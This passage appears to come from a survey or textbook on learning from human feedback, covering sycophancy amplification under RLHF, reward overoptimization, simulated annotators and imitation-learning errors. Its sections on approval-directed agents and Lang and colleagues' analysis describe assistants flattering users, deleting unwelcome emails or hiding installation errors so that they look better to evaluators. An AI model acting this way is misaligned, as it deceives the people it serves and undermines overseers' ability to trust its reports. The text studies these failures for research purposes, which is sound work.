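Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails, because a system can distinguish two things and still receive the same reward for both. An email assistant may represent the difference between a useful draft and a flattering one well, but if the reward model scores flattery higher, training will favour flattery. Continual relearning, his other reply, is stronger. It resembles collecting fresh comparisons on a model's current drafts, and it can correct mistakes as long as people notice them in time and the system cannot influence their verdicts. Neither condition holds for Yudkowsky's machine.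 His argument shows that good performance in training guarantees nothing about such a machine, but it does not show how likely the failure is. Yudkowsky also grants Hibbard's assumption that faces reveal happiness under ordinary conditions, which laboratory studies have since examined.

### Judging the plan instead of the result

In the 2010s the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would take the actions an overseer would approve of, without treating the overseer's approval as an outcome to bring about. Suppose a tenant's assistant writes an email to her landlord, and the landlord sends her an angry reply. An assistant that pursues her approval might delete the reply before she sees it, so that she will be happy with the email. An approval-directed assistant would leave the reply alone, because she would reject the plan to delete it if asked now.

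*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post on GreaterWrong, a viewer for the forum LessWrong, reassesses Christiano's proposal. It starts from Abram Demski's 2018 comparison between manipulating a scoring program and manipulating a human evaluator. An agent that maximises the program's output can succeed by rewriting the program. The remedy is to score each plan with the current program, which would give a plan to rewrite it a low score. The proposal applies the same remedy to the human, whom a system might otherwise deceive or brainwash.

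Demski also saw two difficulties. The first is that the overseer cannot inspect the plans directly, because there would be billions or trillions of them, expressed in terms that only the AI uses. The system therefore needs a learned model of the overseer's approval, which will sometimes predict approval for plans that the overseer would not approve. A system that searches a great many plans for the one with the highest predicted approval will tend to find those errors, so the proposal doesn't remove the optimisation pressure on the model. The second difficulty is that even an accurate model is limited by what the overseer knows. If the AI is inventing new technology, it will consider plans that the overseer cannot understand or judge.

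The post dismisses Christiano's own methods for building such agents but finds support for the idea in human pride. In its example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and would enjoy the approval. But imagining how Hugh would react to the trick puts him off. If people sometimes work like this, it is at least possible for an intelligent system to do so. The analogy does not resolve Demski's difficulties. Alex's idea of Hugh may be wrong, and a commenter on the post asked what would correct it. The post's author replied that the post contained no plan for aligning AI.

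### How a small bias grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove how optimising for a faulty reward affects an ordinary language model. The sycophancy they study is agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

Their starting point is the usual RLHF objective, a high average reward with a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which they call the base policy. If training solved this problem exactly, the probability of each answer y would become

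π(y) = π_base(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z

where π_base(y) is its probability under the base policy and r(y) is its reward. Z is the average of e^(β·r) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In this formula β measures optimisation pressure, so a light penalty means a large β. It has nothing to do with the β of the previous sections, which described how reliably people choose.

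Suppose a user wrongly claims that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The base policy agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Assume that all correcting answers earn the same reward and all agreeing answers earn 0.5 more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap corresponds to annotators preferring agreement about 62% of the time. With β = 1, optimisation multiplies the weight of agreement by e^0.5, or about 1.65, so its share rises to 0.3 × 1.65 / (0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7), or about 41%.

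| β | Agreement, if the base policy agrees 30% of the time | Agreement, if the base policy agrees 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 76% | 7% |
| 8 | 96% | 36% |

The annotators' preference is the same in every row, so a mild preference for agreement in individual comparisons can produce a model that almost always agrees.

The general result covers any measurable feature g of an answer, such as agreement, length or the number of apologies:

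change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature also tend to have a larger weight e^(β·r), with both measured over the base policy's answers. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change in frequency = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the feature's frequency under the base policy, m₁ is the average weight of answers that have it, and m₀ is the average weight of those that do not. In the example with β = 1 and correcting answers at zero reward, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.65 − 1) / 1.19, or about 11 percentage points.

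Shapira and colleagues say that the amplification effectively disappears when the base policy is confident of its answer whatever the user believes, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The last column of the table shows that this holds only under light pressure. At β = 8, even a base policy that agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing 36% of the time. Only an answer with zero probability is completely safe from amplification, since reweighting cannot raise it. The theorem therefore describes the growth of behaviour that the base policy already shows, whereas Yudkowsky feared behaviour that nobody had seen before.

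When rewards vary within each group, whether training raises or lowers agreement can depend on β. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a counterexample. In an adapted version, every correcting answer earns a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually charming, earn 3. At β = 1, agreement falls from 30% to 16%, because most agreeing answers score badly. At β = 4, it rises to 93%, nearly all of it from the charming answers. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model, at β = 1, would conclude that training had reduced sycophancy.

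Developers can also optimise for reward without further training by using best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance formula for this method, in which the weight depends on an answer's rank rather than the size of its reward. In the simple example, selection returns an agreeing answer unless all N answers are corrections, so agreement rises to 76% with four answers and 94% with eight. These figures would be the same whether the reward gap was 0.01 or 0.5. In practice, the rewards for agreeing answers and corrections overlap, which weakens the effect. Simulation studies have measured how quality changes as this kind of optimisation increases.

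### From comparisons to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap that optimisation amplifies to mixed pairs, which are comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average over these pairs of the log-odds log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. A preference of 50% contributes zero, and one of 62% contributes about 0.5. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, the statistic equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

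The average log-odds can favour correction even when annotators choose agreement more often. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09 because a lopsided loss counts for far more than a narrow win. The average reward therefore favours correction.

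The average reward predicts only the effect of very light optimisation. In this example, a policy that began at 30% agreement would still reach 37% at β = 1, because training would move it away from the few dangerous agreeing answers and towards the other agreeing answers. A developer who checks only whether correction earns more on average could miss this increase.

The result is also weaker when people's choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, Shapira and colleagues guarantee a reward gap in favour of agreement only if the bias exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 5 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.56. The 62% preference in the example is 0.49 in log-odds, just short of the threshold.

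The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a debate can still train the reward model to reward agreement. Annotators may favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are common, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

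Random errors weaken the recorded preference but don't reverse it, as long as they flip fewer than half of the choices. Suppose annotators prefer the correcting answer 70% of the time, and an unreliable interface then flips 20% of their choices at random. The recorded preference is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. In general, flipping a fraction f of choices multiplies the preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2f. In this example, the reward gap in favour of correction shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, so training at β = 1 reduces agreement from 30% to 21%, compared with 16% without the flips. Collecting more comparisons makes the preference for correction easier to detect, whereas with the biased annotators it would only confirm their preference for agreement.

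The contrast holds exactly for a single pair of answers but can fail in an average over many pairs, because random flips weaken strong preferences more than mild ones. In the example with the dangerous answers, flipping 20% of choices would turn 60% into 56% and 1% into 21%, and move the bias statistic from −0.09 to +0.08. Errors that were random in every comparison would tilt the average towards agreement by making people's objections to the dangerous answers look weaker than they were.

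### Tests on reward models and a proposed penalty

To measure how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions that included a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

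On about 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user's mistake had a higher average reward than answers that corrected it. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Training on these reward models would therefore sometimes reward agreement with mistakes, even though corrections scored higher on most prompts.

The figure is only a rough measure of a preference for agreement. The instruction to support the user also produces a warmer and more assured style, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident prose would show the same gap. In one of their sample prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing does not affirm a false belief. They also note that companies often use much larger reward models, so the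 share in commercial systems could differ.

They then tested whether the gaps predict the effect of selection. A second model wrote N answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. As N grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's, which the theorem does not guarantee. The result is not evidence about the annotators, because the experiment measured finished reward models and not the comparisons used to train them. The second model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before, but this compares only one pair of models.

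The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues asked for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that agrees no more often than the base policy did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that the penalty which produces it is

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the simple example λ is 0.5 at every β, which cancels the reward gap and holds agreement at 30%. The penalty only prevents an increase, so the model would still agree with the muscle myth three times in ten. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. It holds the average steady, though agreement may rise on some prompts and fall on others.

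To apply the penalty, the developer needs a program that detects agreement and must also know which of the users' beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues warn that it is hard for detectors to distinguish neutrality from soft endorsement, and that optimisation may exploit their mistakes. Suppose the detector misses one kind of soft endorsement that makes up a tenth of the agreeing answers. Those answers keep their extra 0.5 reward. Agreement rises only slightly at β = 1, to 31%, but it reaches 73% at β = 8, mostly in the form that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal.

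### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Annotators who don't favour flattery can also reward the wrong behaviour, because they don't see everything the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their evaluator sees observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened. She compares two episodes by their expected value under that belief, with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The developer trains on her choices as if she had seen everything. With enough data, training favours the policy that looks best to her.

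One of their examples is an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. It can try the installation with error messages visible, try it with a command that suppresses them, or skip the task. If the log is empty, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. In an illustration with invented numbers, an attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair, and skipping 0.

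| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent value if the user thinks an empty log means a hidden failure 10% of the time | Apparent value if she thinks so 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Skips the task | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

The trusting user values an empty log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6 and a visible error at −5, so her feedback trains the assistant to hide errors, while the suspicious user's feedback trains it to show them. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy makes the evaluator overestimate it by more than she would overestimate the best policy, and so looks better to her.

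An evaluator's suspicion can also lead an assistant to behave worse. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation leaves no message, and the assistant can choose to print a long log that the user would prefer not to read. A user who suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the task will reward the log, though a silent success would have served her better. This is overjustification, in which the evaluator underestimates a policy less, but the policy serves her true values less well. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

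Their main theorem applies when the policy that looks best is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not look best. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof takes only a few steps. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Compared with the best policy, the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so its overestimate minus its underestimate must be larger. This means that the overestimate has grown (deceptive inflation), the underestimate has shrunk (overjustification), or both. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same comparisons. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and it does not establish how large the loss will be.

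The proof does not assume any intention to deceive. More annotators would not help if they all saw the same log and interpreted it in the same way. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because her guesses about an empty log would then be right on average. Experiments with real evaluators have tested whether training teaches models to mislead them.

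A developer who knows what the evaluator believed can do better by fitting the reward to her beliefs about each episode. This sometimes identifies the true values completely, as in the example with the long log, but it does not in the example with hidden errors. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so comparisons reveal only an average of the values of success with and without suppression. A reward that strongly favours success with suppression would fit the feedback as well as the true one, and training on it would again teach the assistant to hide errors.

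Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated evaluator in four settings. Standard training never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three settings, although they attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback was not enough to determine the answer. They also prove that small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the reward, provided that the feedback would identify the reward if those beliefs were known exactly.

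Real people's beliefs are the main obstacle. They differ from person to person, and nobody watching a complex system forms a belief about its entire state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only people's expectations about the features that matter to them, or combining a few labour-intensive evaluations in which the person sees everything with many that take less effort. Evaluators could also question the system about what it did, but the developer would then need a way to get truthful answers from it, which Lang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

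## Simulation studies in which the true reward is known

A simulation usually starts from a task that already has a programmed reward, such as how far a robot walks. A program uses that reward to generate ratings, choices or demonstrations, and the learning algorithm receives only this feedback. The researcher then scores the trained policy on the original reward.

The researcher can also derive several types of feedback from the same reward and the same recordings, so that differences between annotators do not distort the comparison between types. She can add one kind of error at a time, in a known amount.

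### Six types of feedback from one reward

Metz and colleagues (2025) compared six types of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six involve teaching a body, such as a humanoid or a four-legged "ant", to move, one involves sweeping an object towards a target with a robot arm, and three are driving tasks. The researchers trained expert policies on the true reward in each environment. They cut clips of up to 50 steps from the behaviour of four experts at 20 stages of their training, so the clips ranged from clumsy to skilled.

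| Feedback | How the program produces it | What added noise changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Divides the range of total rewards into ten equal bands and gives each clip its band, from 1 to 10 | The rating |
| Comparison | Picks the clip with the higher total reward and leaves out near-ties | The totals behind the choice |
| Demonstration | Lets the experts act from the clip's starting point and keeps the best attempt | The recorded situations and actions |
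| Correction | Pairs the original clip with the best expert attempt, if that attempt scores higher | The totals behind the choice |
| Description | Groups similar moments and reports the average reward of each group | The reported average |
| Descriptive preference | Picks the group with the higher average reward | The averages behind the choice |

Each dataset contained 10,000 clips or groups. For each type of feedback, Metz and colleagues fitted a reward model and then trained a new policy on it by reinforcement learning, usually repeating this with five datasets.

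When the feedback contained no errors, some types produced policies as good as the experts in three of the environments. For the ant and a simulated swimmer, policies did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did best for the swimmer. Other types of feedback often matched or beat comparisons.

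Descriptions probably succeeded largely because they contain so much information. A rating reduces 50 steps to one of ten numbers and doesn't show which steps were good. A description gives the exact average reward for a group of about 50 similar moments. To match this, a person would have to look at a set of joint angles and speeds and state the reward, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect. Comparisons also worked relatively well with small datasets. Performance fell more with ratings and descriptions, though the way the researchers shrank the datasets may have put those two at a disadvantage.

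The demonstrators were imperfect too. On the two-legged walker task, the four experts' average total reward ranged from 3,717 to 5,860, and there was no optimal policy to compare them with.

A reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy performed. For the ant, learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but the policies were mediocre. For the humanoid, the correlations were lower, especially with demonstrations, yet some policies came close to the experts. The humanoid result is less surprising given the mathematical results on ambiguity, because very different rewards can make the same behaviour best. The ant result may arise because researchers measure the correlation on recorded clips, while a new policy can reach situations that the clips do not cover.

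Noise reduced this correlation most for ratings and comparisons and less for descriptions. Demonstrations had a lower correlation to begin with, and noise reduced it only a little. The policies were often more robust to noise than the reward models, though the swimmer was more sensitive than the half-cheetah or the one-legged hopper. Moderate noise sometimes improved the policy, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise mainly changes choices between nearly identical clips, which makes the reward model rely on clearer differences. Their noise did not systematically favour any kind of behaviour, so its mild effects are little evidence of how biased feedback would affect training.

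### Combining channels

Metz and colleagues also combined the six reward models. They put the outputs on a common scale and averaged them, either equally or with more weight on models whose predictions were less uncertain. For the half-cheetah, the combination matched the best single model and clearly beat the six models' average performance. For the two-legged walker, it did no better than that average, and sometimes worse.

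A preliminary experiment on the half-cheetah, with feedback on single steps and four training runs, suggests why. Corrections were the weakest feedback type. Every pair without them did better than either of its types alone, and combinations of three without them also did well, but a combination of four that included them did relatively poorly. So averaging can cancel errors that differ between feedback types, but a bad type still worsens the result. A researcher running a simulation can identify the bad type by checking the true reward, but a developer working with real people would need another way.

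### Annotators with programmed faults

Metz and colleagues made their simulated annotators imprecise, but people also have more specific faults. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of simulated annotators, or "teachers", that compare two clips. Each teacher has one fault, except for a perfect teacher that serves as the reference.

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
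| Inconsistent | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, so errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the difference |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if both clips are poor |
| Tie-calling | Declares a tie if the clips are close |

The short-sighted teacher gives a step only 35% of the final step's weight if it comes ten steps earlier.

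Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Wrong answers did the most damage, and both algorithms often performed poorly with the inconsistent and mistaken teachers. Skipping questions and calling ties did much less harm. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, they led to better policies than perfect answers did. A perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and the reward model may then learn from a trivial difference. Lee and colleagues don't classify short-sightedness as harmful or harmless. It should matter little when a robot walks steadily, because the end of a clip looks like the beginning, but it should matter more when an early move decides the outcome.

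The inconsistent and mistaken teachers can make the same number of errors but cause different problems. If two clips differ in reward by 0.1, the inconsistent teacher picks the worse one 47.5% of the time, but for a difference of 5 this falls to 0.7%. The mistaken teacher is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper that uses both teachers, notes that the mistaken teacher produces labels that no reward function can explain. For example, suppose clip A is better than B, and B is better than C. The mistaken teacher picks the better clip in each pair 90% of the time. But under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, then A must beat C about 99% of the time, so no set of rewards fits the teacher's choices on all three pairs.

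Both teachers ignore everything about the clips except the reward. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the chance of an error depend on features of the two clips. Such a teacher might judge slow movements well and fast ones badly. This is closer to a real person's blind spots, and it allows simulations to include errors concentrated on one kind of behaviour.

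### How quality changes under optimisation

The robot studies mostly compare policies after training, whereas Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimisation increases. They worked with language models, for which no programmed reward exists, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies for the gold model, using its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

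At first both scores rose. Then the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. Let R be the average gold score, with the starting policy at zero, and let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n selection, where the proxy picks the best of n answers, Gao and colleagues found that

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

and for reinforcement learning that

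R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the ones in earlier formulas. In the first formula, α is the initial rate at which quality improves, and β determines how quickly that rate falls.

In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α / 2β. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL is 4. The KL for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so a KL of 4 means choosing from about 150 answers.

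| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and the benefit declines slowly after the peak. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that β was smaller for larger proxies, so quality declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at nearly the same KL.

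In these experiments, the usual KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given KL, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to errors that grow as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. Suppose instead that the proxy score equalled the gold score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score would then select partly for high noise, so on average only half of the apparent improvement would be real. But that half would still grow as the proxy score rose,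 so noise of this kind cannot make quality fall.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training should reduce this problem. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by β · d · log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains, and reports a similar decline for direct preference optimisation.

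### Later tests of the curve

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) and tested medical answers on data unlike the training set. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar test on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

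*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the pattern with best-of-n selection on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The true reward there is whether the answer is correct, so the decline doesn't depend on a gold model's scores. A pessimistic correction, which guards against selecting unfamiliar answers that the reward model may have overrated, removed the decline. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that another version of best-of-n, which limits how far the choice strays from the starting policy, never gets worse as n grows. The decline therefore depends partly on how developers use the reward model.

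Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their mathematical model, the most that any policy can gain is

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

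where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and only more data can.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the highest gold score that each proxy reached grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 therefore adds slightly less than going from 1,000 to 10,000. For the smallest proxy, log M fit the data about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth is slow either way. The same pattern held when random errors changed 33.6% of the labels. They tested best-of-n selection and a mathematical idealisation of reinforcement learning, but trained no policies.

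*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three alternatives to a rise followed by a fall, in which quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls first and then recovers. The result depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example of harmless error, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward and so still ranks every answer correctly.

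A model trained for legal reasoning is close to the opposite extreme. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 of training to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. The KL, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point, was still below 0.01 at step 45, so a developer cannot assume that a small KL is safe. On a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points over the whole of training, while the answers became longer and used more citations and legal jargon.

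### What simulated people leave out

A simulated annotator makes only the errors programmed into it. None of the B-Pref teachers favours flattery, for example, so the benchmark can't measure the harm flattery would do. Metz and colleagues say their simulated noise may understate human error because it leaves out wrong clicks and misunderstandings.

Researchers can instead use language models as simulated annotators, which make unplanned errors. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early framework of this kind, reproduced over-optimisation. But its simulated annotators preferred whichever answer came first in the prompt, and also preferred answers from the same model they were based on. The best training settings for simulated feedback also differed from those for human feedback.

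The design also assumes that a true reward exists. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers available, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the pothole as an improvement, though most people would presumably say the answer is a sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. It also leaves out disagreement between annotators, because all the labels come from one gold model.

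## Studies of people giving demonstrations and corrections

The simulated demonstrators in the previous section were trained policies that acted only on the current situation. People remember what they just did, have their own ways of doing a task and differ in skill. They also leave things out, and these omissions affect training as much as their mistakes do.

A person usually demonstrates a task to a robot by operating it remotely, which is called teleoperation. A computer records the camera images, joint positions and operator's command at each moment, and training fits a policy that gives the same command in the same situation. Developers of self-driving cars record the view from the car along with the driver's steering and braking. For a language model, an annotator writes an answer to an instruction. Teleoperation is the slowest of the three. According to Bıyık's *Training Robots with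 Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, adapting a general-purpose robot model to one new task usually takes hundreds of demonstrations, so developers have a reason to accept data from whoever is available.

### Differences in skill and style

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared data from operators of different skill. For each of several tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations, and a group of two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators recorded 50 each. One task was to pick up a square nut in a simulator and fit it onto a rod. The table shows the success rates of policies trained to copy the demonstrations, both for a plain version that uses only the current moment and for one that also has a memory of earlier moments.

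| Demonstrations | Plain copying | Copying with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the inexperienced pair | 22% | 39% |
| 100 from the adequate pair | 27% | 45% |
| 100 from the experienced pair | 59% | 66% |
| 200 from the inexperienced and adequate pairs | 29% | 55% |
| 200 from the inexperienced and experienced pairs | 47% | 73% |
| 300 from all six | 53% | 78% |
| 200 from the single operator | 79% | 84% |

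A hundred demonstrations from the experienced pair were more useful than 200 from the other four people. But whether poor data does harm depends on the learner. When the inexperienced pair's demonstrations were added to the experienced pair's, the success rate of plain copying fell from 59% to 47%, while the version with memory improved from 66% to 73%. On an easier task, moving a can between bins, the version with memory succeeded every time with either the single operator's data or the mixed data.

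The single operator's advantage could come from skill or from consistency. If two people grip the nut at different points, a policy that averages their movements may close the gripper between those points. Mandlekar and colleagues think both skill and consistency contributed, but their design can't separate them, and with two people in each group, one unusual operator could shift a result. The success rates are also the best that each policy reached at any point in training, so a developer who can't test every version on a real robot would probably do worse.

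The study also shows that comparing algorithms on machine-made demonstrations can lead a developer to choose the worse one for human demonstrations. On the can task, with data produced by a partly trained policy, an algorithm called BCQ, which learns from recordings marked as successes or failures, succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 69% for copying with memory. With data from the six people, BCQ's success rate fell to 63% and that of copying with memory rose to 100%.

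### Copying the wrong cue

Demonstrations record what a person did but not why. A policy trained on them may therefore respond to something that merely accompanied the real reason, an error known as causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network is driving and a pedestrian appears, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the car keeps going. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to predict braking from the pedestrian instead.

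De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in video games and simple control tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies with this input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the policies with the added input predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse. The demonstrations were synthetic, so these tests show that the error can happen, but not how often human data cause it.

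They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one without it. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other policy did and had 6.5 collisions rather than 3.4, though the results varied widely.

This seems to conflict with the robot-arm study, where memory raised success from 17% to 71% on a task in which two arms pass a hammer between them. Memory probably helps when the right action depends on which stage of the task the robot has reached, and hurts when the last action predicts the next one so well that the policy simply repeats it. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

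As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, so that it can act as many candidate policies. The developer finds situations in which the candidates disagree and asks the expert what to do there. If the brake light is off and a pedestrian is in the road, the expert would say to brake, which rules out the candidates that rely on the light. If no expert is available, the developer can run the candidates and compare their results, but this requires a reward.

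Much larger datasets have not removed the problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than a million robot recordings from separate collections. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different collection. In another test, they trained a policy on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one camera position and demonstrations of a second instruction filmed from another. When given the second instruction with the camera in the first position, the robot carried out the first.

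Xing and colleagues explain this with a model of two collections that share no tasks and no viewpoints. The strength of the link between viewpoint and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

link = 4 / (4 + D)

where D is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two collections, measured in bits. If each laboratory filmed one task from one viewpoint, D is 0 and the viewpoint gives the task away completely. If each filmed four tasks equally often from four viewpoints, D is 8 and the link falls to 0.33. The viewpoint still reveals which laboratory made the recording, and so still rules out half the tasks. To remove that clue, the collections have to overlap, for example by filming the same tasks from the same viewpoints.

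The same confusion can arise within a single person's data. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), the cup that a robot should grasp always stands in the same position relative to a bowl, so the robot can succeed in training by locating the bowl. More demonstrations with the same arrangement would not help, because more data reduces such shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, 2026). Hiding the misleading input, like covering the dashboard, also works, but the policy may need that input for other tasks.

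### What competent people leave out

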